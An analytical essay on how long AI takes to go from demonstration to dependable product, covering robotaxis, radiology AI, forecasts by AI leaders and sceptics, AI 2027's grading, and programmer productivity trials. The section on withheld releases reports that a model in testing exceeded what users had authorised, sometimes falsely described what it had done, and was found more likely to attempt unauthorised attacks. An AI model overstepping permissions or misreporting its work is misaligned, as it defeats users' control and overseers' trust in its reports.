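| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would use driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened a service with no driver to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels carrying paying passengers in 2021 | Argo AI, the company Ford had backed to build the system, closed in 2022 |
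| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive took place in 2017 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Large-scale robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise charged for driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022, and GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
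| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day, in the early 2020s | About 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

These were sales promises to investors and customers, and several of the companies needed money or partners at the time. But Google had little need to raise funds in 2012, and its engineers gave similar dates. Chris Urmson, who led the project, said in a 2015 talk that he wanted to make sure his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence at sixteen.

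Some observers then became too pessimistic. Cross wrote in the 2020 *Economist* article *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in* that self-driving cars were delayed and "may never arrive at all". Waymo opened its driverless service to the public later that year. Cross's pessimism fits David's account of disappointed observers who overreact when enthusiasts' predicted dates pass.

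### What held driverless cars up

Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death for every 90 million miles, which is a demanding standard for driverless cars. A driverless car that makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, on average, has a 99% chance of completing a ten-mile demonstration without one, but a fleet of these cars driving a million miles a week would make about a thousand such mistakes in that time.

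Companies that tested cars in California had to report how often the safety driver took over because the system had failed or safety required it. Google's cars, later Waymo's, averaged 1,244 miles between takeovers in the first report, for 2014–2015, and 11,017 miles in 2018. Companies had some freedom over what to count, and many of the takeovers did not prevent a crash. Still, a ninefold improvement in about three years is close to the halving every year assumed above, and Waymo did not open to the public without a driver until nearly two years later.

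The remaining mistakes involved unusual events. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US crash investigators found that the software had kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and had discarded her earlier path each time, so it could not predict where she was going. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was not watching the road.

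Regulatory approval was a smaller obstacle, at least in Arizona, where Waymo started. The state had invited companies to test there since 2015 and imposed few conditions. Waymo launched a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018, but it kept safety drivers in the cars and took nearly two more years to open a fully driverless service to everyone. Since the state was not holding it back, the company must have thought the system, or its operation, was not ready. Regulators did add to the wait in San Francisco, where Waymo was carrying its own staff without drivers in 2022 but could not charge the public for such rides until California allowed it in August 2023.

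Regulators can also withdraw approval. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the car pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because officials said the company had withheld information, and the service did not recover.

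Much of the time since 2020 has gone into expanding the service and meeting its costs. Waymo has to buy and equip cars, map each city, build depots and employ people who can help a car that is stuck. It added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, which brought its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month. But nearly half the miles the cars drove had no passenger, so the fare for each mile with a passenger has to cover the cost of driving almost two.

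Published safety comparisons favour Waymo. Its researchers reported in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. In an earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, the cars caused two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, against an expected 26 for human drivers. Waymo had an interest in both results, but insurance claims come from outside the company and would be hard to hide. The comparisons are weaker evidence about deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate was lower than that of human drivers.

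Even a system this safe can be unreliable, and an average taken over ordinary days does not show failures that affect every car at once. When the power went out across much of San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote workers, and the surge of requests caused delays.

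A public driverless service opened 13 years after the Urban Challenge. It took that long mostly because the cars could not yet handle rare events as well as a person can. Since then, delays have come mostly from raising money, getting permits and expanding to new cities.

### Radiology: a forecast about one task

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, said it was "quite obvious that we should stop training radiologists". He expected computers to read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten, and both deadlines have passed.

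In November 2017 researchers at Stanford presented CheXNet, a neural network that detected pneumonia on 420 chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists. But in 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported that pneumonia detectors did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. Their networks could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Since pneumonia was far more common at one of the hospitals, a network could score well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

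Companies have since put many such tools on sale. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. Most help a radiologist with one kind of finding, such as bleeding in the brain or a broken bone. Even dozens of them together would not cover everything a radiologist might notice.

Demand for radiologists did not fall. Cross noted a global shortage in 2020. According to the *New York Times*, the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, although it was using more than 250 AI models. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. She also reported that radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices had risen by over a third, so the real increase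 was closer to a tenth.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The correction is fair but incomplete, because his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if reading images was most of the job.

One study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also decide which scan a patient needs, supervise the scanning, discuss results with other doctors, carry out procedures such as biopsies, and teach. If AI cut interpretation time to zero and changed nothing else, a radiologist could handle at most about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64). A hospital with a steady workload would then need about a third fewer radiologists. But the workload has been growing, and quicker or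 cheaper scans give doctors a reason to order more.

### What the MASAI trial tested

The best evidence on AI in routine reading comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with low scores, and two read those with the highest scores, with suspicious areas marked by the system.

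Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in the control group. The false alarm rate was nearly the same (1.5% with AI and 1.4% in the control group), and the number of readings was 44% lower with AI.

Finding more cancers in screening is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment. In results published in January 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if its rate was at most 20% higher. The data ruled out an increase of more than 18%, so the method met that standard. The trial did not show that AI was better, because the 12% reduction could have been chance.

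A radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so MASAI supports using AI to replace the second reader on most scans but does not show that the system could work alone. The final result came almost five years after the first patient enrolled, because interval cancers take time to appear. Better software would not shorten a trial like this, and by the time the results are published, the company will usually have released a newer version.

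### Releases that companies withhold

Some of the delay between demonstration and release is deliberate. In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model, but held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce misleading text. It released that version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Two months later the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards against using it to find such weaknesses.

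In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over concerns about whether it would work as customers expected. In both earlier cases, the companies had worried about what people might do with a system that worked. Astra wrote better than its predecessors and managed long tasks with less help. But Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

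The two results may be connected. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permissions. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that tries every way around it will sometimes do something it wasn't permitted to do. Progress towards longer tasks can therefore make a system less dependable for a time.

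Results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how little a single test can establish. OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds the task's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Yet in its own simulations, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. Even on one test, a clean record is weak evidence unless it covers many runs. By the rule given earlier, a hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%, which would be far too high for an agent that works for millions of people.

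OpenAI decided not to release this version of GPT-6.1 Astra, but planned to train its base further with reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models on it, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Customers may still get much of its ability under another name. A forecast of October 2026 would be right for the capability but too early for the product, by however long that later release takes.

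### Which tasks have a short distance

The distance depends heavily on what an undetected error costs and how cheaply someone can check the work. Suppose that a person charges \$100 for a task, an AI system does it for \$5 with 80% success, and checking the result costs \$20. If the customer checks every result and has a person redo the failures, the average cost is

$$5+20+0.2\times100=45$$

dollars, less than half the price of doing the work by hand. An AI system that fails one time in five is already worth buying. Now suppose that checking is impossible and that each error does \$10,000 of damage. The average cost is \$2,005, and the system becomes cheaper than a person only when it fails less than once in about 105 tasks.

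A coding assistant can be useful even if it makes frequent mistakes, because a developer can often test in seconds code that would have taken an hour to write, and can undo a bad change. GitHub put its coding assistant on general sale in June 2022, a year after previewing it, although many of its suggestions were wrong. Translating a menu or drafting a letter is similar, since the user sees the result before relying on it.

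Checking helps much less with driving. A supervisor has to watch the road for the whole journey, which takes as long as driving, and people are bad at staying alert when they rarely have to act. Carmakers could sell driver assistance years before driverless cars, but this saved drivers more effort than time. In medicine, the difficulty is that a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or two.

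Easy checking also helps developers improve a system, so AI often improves fastest on tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark answers and developers can use the marks for training. In law, management or the choice of a research question, feedback is slow and experts disagree, so both training and checking are harder.

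Developers can get from a demonstration to a dependable product sooner by narrowing the job. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina and decides whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. It correctly identified 87% of patients with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and 90% of those without it. That was good enough because a positive result leads to an appointment with a specialist and a negative one to another test a year later. Waymo narrowed its job by starting in a few sunny suburbs with wide roads. But developers have to test the system again each time they widen the job, so a company can have a dependable product in one city and still be years from having one everywhere.

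## Recent predictions with short deadlines

Since 2022 the heads of AI companies have often predicted what AI would do within months or a couple of years, and some of their critics have made claims that events could soon disprove. Each row of the table below has the speaker's words, the latest deadline that fits them, what had happened by then and what has happened since. For both groups, an event that comes after its deadline counts as a miss. The quotations from Musk, Marcus, Schrittwieser and Taylor come from Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review that also grades some of the other predictions.

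| Who and when | Words | Deadline | By the deadline | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta, January 2022 | A model trained on text is "never going to learn" that pushing a table moves the object on it | None | – | Wrong by 2023, when chatbots answered such questions correctly |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist, March 2022 | "Deep learning is hitting a wall" | None | – | Wrong about test scores within four months |
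| Jessica Taylor, 2023 | A puzzle "that's easy for humans" would probably still defeat AI | End of 2025 | Missed, by her own judgement | – |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed: AI was ahead on some tasks and behind on others | Still uneven in November 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Half met: companies paid for coding agents, but a material change in output was unproven | Use of coding agents has grown |
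| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, January 2025 | Meta and others would probably have an AI that is "a sort of midlevel engineer" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed: agents wrote code but needed an engineer's supervision | In July 2026 he said agents had advanced more slowly than he expected |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | "No single system will solve more than 4" of a list of hard tasks | End of 2025 | Correct | The list belongs to a bet that runs until the end of 2027 |
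| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | 10 September 2025 | Missed: about half at Anthropic | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 |
| The same interview | In twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" | 10 March 2026 | Missed, going by Anthropic's later figures | As above |
| Julian Schrittwieser, AI researcher, 2025 | Models will "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Met at a 50% success rate, missed at 80% | – |
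| OpenAI, October 2025 | "An automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure | The company is aiming for a full AI researcher by March 2028 |

### Whose code counts

Amodei was answering a question about jobs in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He expected programmers to keep deciding what an app should do, how it should fit with other code and whether its design was secure. He did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all code, but Amodei later defended the prediction by pointing to Anthropic and some of its customers.

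In October 2025, seven months after the interview, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* graded the prediction, using public statements and conversations with Anthropic staff. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, found that the answer depended on which code one counted. "Merged" code is code a team has accepted into its shared code base.

| Whose code | AI's share in 2025 | Later figures |
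|---|---|---|
| Large companies | About 25–30% in public estimates | Google: 75% of new code in 2026 |
| Anthropic, merged code | About 50% in October | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% of "contributions" in September 2026 |
| A minority of Anthropic's teams, merged code | About 90% in October | – |
| Anthropic, all useful code, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | – |

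The prediction was far too early for programmers in general, but about right for a few teams at Anthropic. Across the whole company, AI seems to have reached 90% between May and September 2026, if merged code and "contributions" are the same thing. That is 14 to 18 months after the interview, two to three times the longest wait Amodei had predicted.

Redwood Research interpreted his words as a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. The post's author had expected failure and claimed a little over one "bit" of credit, a modest win on a single question. A forecaster gains one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability that a rival gave it, so the author must have put the chance of failure slightly above 70%.

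Informal remarks about this figure have been unreliable. In October 2025 Amodei said his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, he said it applied to many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists repeated his first statement. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, said the share across the company was "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's own figure for May 2026 was over 80%.

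The latest figures come from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions in September 2026, and that the average engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes, and that no outsider has verified its internal data.

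Even an exact share would be a poor guide to productivity. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 more, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of the engineer's work, and some of the extra lines may be worth very little. Redwood guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

The two figures in the prospectus are also hard to reconcile. If the average engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024, the average is now 4,500, and a 10% human share would be 450 lines. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more than four times as much by hand as they did before, so either AI's share of the volume is nearer 98% or Anthropic does not measure contributions by volume.

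### Agents, engineers and interns

Altman wrote that agents "may" join the workforce, which made his prediction hard to prove wrong. Companies did buy coding agents. Anthropic's had reached annualised revenue of $500 million by September 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Agents sold as personal assistants for tasks such as booking trips or ordering food attracted few regular users.

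In April 2025, Zuckerberg also predicted that AI would write most of the code for some of Meta's own AI projects within 12 to 18 months. This is easier to measure than whether an AI is as good as a "midlevel engineer", but only Meta has the data. In July 2026 he said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected, which is useful evidence because he had no commercial reason to say it.

Whether Schrittwieser's prediction came true depends on the success rate required, which he did not specify. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, at least twice the eight hours he predicted. At an 80% success rate it is about three hours, less than half of what he predicted and too short for a buyer who needed a dependable day's work.

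OpenAI set a goal of building an AI research intern, and Altman warned that the company might "totally fail" to reach it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI wrote the definition, collected the data and judged the result itself. People still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, so whether OpenAI met the goal depends on how much help an intern is allowed.

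Musk's prediction has no agreed test. Taylor graded it "mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. METR's results on philosophical arguments showed that those abilities were still uneven in November 2026.

### AI 2027 and its grading

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made dozens of dated predictions in the form of a story. AI takes over programming at a leading company around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far better than people at everything, by the end of that year. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. One of them, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for an AI that could match the best engineers at coding. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but that a specific one is worth working out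 in detail even if it is unlikely.

In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated a pace for each quantity, with 1 meaning that progress matched the scenario's speed and 0.5 that it was half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, such valuations reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that figure in October. The rise took six months instead of the predicted two, a pace of about 0.33.

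OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%.

The team averaged the results by category and concluded that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the team had published, which contained an error. One of the lowest scores was for how much AI speeds up research. An author explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the initial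 speed-up.

To turn a pace into a new date, the team stretches the time since publication. If an event happens at date $d$ in the scenario and the pace is $p$, the new date is

$$2025.25+\frac{d-2025.25}{p},$$

where 2025.25 is the beginning of April 2025. The results are very sensitive to the pace:

| Pace | AI takes over programming (start of 2027 in the scenario) | Superintelligence (end of 2027 in the scenario) |
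|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

At 65%, the first event comes 11 months later than in the scenario and the second 18 months later. The formula assumes a constant pace. In February the team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

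By July 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at about 75%, and in August at 70 to 90%. The estimate rose partly because the project had removed old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done badly. The project also reported two clear misses. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and a survey showed no growth in how much AI mattered to the public.

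The grade changed again in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92. All the authors now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

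Outsiders cannot check the main evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam cites two economists who found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. He also calculates that AI in the scenario can do tasks more than 100 times longer than those that real AI completes reliably in research. Anthropic's test scores could be ahead of the scenario while AI's performance in ordinary work is far behind it.

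During 2025, the authors moved their forecasts to later dates. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Frequent revision makes a forecaster's accuracy harder to judge, but these revisions followed new evidence, unlike the forecasts that for decades put AI twenty years away.

### Sceptics under the same rule

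People who claim that AI has stalled rarely give a deadline. Marcus's "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" described the state of the field in March 2022. Read as a forecast for the following year, it failed within four months, when Google published Minerva's score on the MATH benchmark. But Marcus also argued that deep learning suited uses where the stakes were low and rough results were good enough. That claim has proved more accurate, since developers have needed a long time to make systems dependable.

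LeCun was wrong about a single fact, what happens to an object on a moving table. He thought this was too obvious for any text to explain, so no language model could learn it. Taylor's puzzle was to produce a sequence of 20 words with a particular pattern of repetitions, and she expected AI to fail on something similar in 2025. She later wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from models that reason at length. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one of them two months later.

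Sceptics have done better when predicting what AI would fail to do at the level of a skilled professional. Marcus's list came from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. It includes following the plot of a new film, writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Taylor thought that at the end of 2025 AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but could not pass as many as four of the tasks. Marcus was right, but his prediction was fairly safe because several tasks on the list were so hard.

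Claims that something will "never" happen are at a disadvantage in any such scoring, because they can be marked wrong if it happens but can't be marked right at any date.

### What each side stands to gain

Predicting early dates helps a company head because investors pay for growth before it happens, and customers may choose a product they expect to improve. Infobae cites the observation that Anthropic's 90% figure also serves as advertising, since the company sells the coding agent that produced the code.

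Companies also have reasons not to exaggerate. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's plans for reducing catastrophic risk depend partly on people trusting what the company says about AI's capabilities. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a figure published there deserves more trust than a remark made on stage.

Companies sometimes have reason to understate what their systems can do, because dangerous abilities make regulation more likely. They still published high Cybench scores in 2025.

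Critics have interests too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on the limits of deep learning, and LeCun co-founded a company pursuing a rival approach. People who warn of rapid progress also gain attention by predicting early dates. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow development, which is more urgent if the danger is a year away. METR needs Anthropic's permission to study the company from inside, and critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that METR can act as an independent check.

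These motives are a reason to look for evidence that the speaker does not control, but they are not proof that a date is wrong. They also don't explain every error. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", although he might not have predicted the specific direction coding took. An error of a year or two is small in a ten-year forecast, but it is longer than the entire three to six months he predicted for code.

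### Why a list of misses has no error rate

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions that 30 people made between 1950 and 2025. Musk made six of them, several about self-driving cars. Only two of the 44 were too pessimistic. One was the roboticist Rodney Brooks's prediction that the era of deep learning would end by 2020.

Keenable collected only misses, so its collection doesn't show how often predictions about AI fail. The failure rate would be 73% if these 30 people made 60 predictions in all, but about 4% if they made 1,000. The search method also partly explains the shortage of pessimists. Something promised by a certain date misses its deadline only by coming late, so a search for missed deadlines will find few predictions that were too cautious.

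The annual State of AI Report has published predictions for the coming year since 2018, and its record is complete enough to calculate a success rate. Its page *The Calls We Got Right* counts 33 of 69 graded predictions as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. A list of only the 23 misses would look much like Keenable's. However, the authors choose and grade the questions themselves, and a forecaster can always raise a success rate by choosing easier questions.

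Some very bold predictions will soon fall due, and it is better to record them before their outcomes are known. In 2025 Musk said AI smarter than any human at anything might come that year and, if not, would come in 2026 "for sure". In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined this last prediction more precisely and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood's Brier score will be less than 0.004 if the prediction fails and about 0.88 if it comes true.

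## How long it takes for the use of AI to show in output

For AI to raise measured output, workers have to finish tasks sooner, teams have to turn the saved time into more or better products, and enough firms have to do this to change a national average. Writing more lines of code is not enough, because customers do not pay for them and national statistics do not count them. People have forecast gains for workers, teams and national economies, and researchers have since measured some of the results.

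### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. The 16 programmers in the trial maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve, and had worked on them for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude models.

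Economists and machine learning experts also forecast the result. The last column of this table applies each percentage to a task that takes two hours without AI:

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
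| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

The margin of error ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been slight, but even 2% longer is far from what anyone had forecast. Afterwards, the programmers still estimated that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, although it had slowed them down. Surveys that ask people how much AI helps them could therefore be wrong even about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

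In an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues, as Becker and colleagues recount, programmers with AI needed 56% less time to write a very simple web server that passed a set of tests they could see. Such servers are a common exercise, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs. The METR programmers were changing projects they knew well, which had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Both results can be right, because AI may save a lot of time on a small new program and slow an expert down on a large old one. Much professional programming falls between the two, so neither figure is a good estimate for a typical programmer.

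METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI seemed to save time, although the results for both groups are also consistent with no effect. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the original programmers 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For the new programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more.

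METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they left out some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour, which gave people less reason to work without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

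An experiment can understate how much time AI saves if programmers keep the tasks best suited to AI out of it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't speed up the other six. AI then saves 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If the programmer keeps three of the four suitable tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 1 hour out of 14, or about 7%.

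An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate the size of this effect. METR's data implied a saving of about 6% overall, and the post's estimates ranged from 5% to 25% depending on the kinds of task and programmer. Its author deliberately chose some assumptions that favoured large savings, so the higher estimates are better read as possible savings than as likely ones.

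It has also become harder to measure how long a task takes. Programmers often work on something else while an AI agent does a task, and they found it difficult to say how long the agent's task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably saving programmers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more.

In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR had expected this difference, since people can use AI to quickly do things they would otherwise not have bothered with.

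Respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the trial that measured a slowdown. They were not the trial's participants, and value differs from speed, but the trial is a good reason to distrust such recollections. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

### When one stage speeds up

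Even a programmer who really does work faster may not help a team to finish more. Someone has to review the new code, test it and release it to users. If the stages of the work can handle $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$ changes a week, the team can finish at most

$$\min(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n)$$

changes a week. The slowest stage is the bottleneck, and speeding up any other stage adds nothing.

Take a team of eight people. Five write code, at two changes a week each, and three review it, at four changes a week each. The team's system for testing and releasing software can handle 13 changes a week. AI then doubles the speed of writing, but not of anything else:

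| | Writing | Review | Release | Finished each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| AI doubles the speed of writing | 20 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| One writer becomes a reviewer | 16 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| The team improves its release system | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Writing changes twice as fast at first raises output by only 20%. Eight unreviewed changes pile up every week, so after ten weeks the reviewers have almost seven weeks of work waiting. Once the team has moved one person and improved its release system, the same eight people finish 60% more than before. A manager who judged AI at the stage shown in the second row would miss most of the gain, as would a factory owner who judged electric power just after replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor.

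Something like the second row happened at a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of them, who came to submit 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a team's shared code) as before. The median reviewer still commented on only about three a month. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%.

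If these figures cover the same period, then for every 100 pull requests before the change there were 209 after it, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 67. The company had dealt with its review bottleneck mainly by letting more work skip human review. Changes written by AI still took 22% longer to get from submission to acceptance than other changes of the same size. Late in the study the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically, which shortened the wait.

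In the changes that developers later undid, He and colleagues found no sign that less human checking had let more mistakes through. These changes rose by a factor of 1.4 per developer, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8 at the level of AI use in April 2026, so the share undone fell slightly. This test is limited because developers undo only the mistakes they notice, and often fix a mistake with a new change instead.

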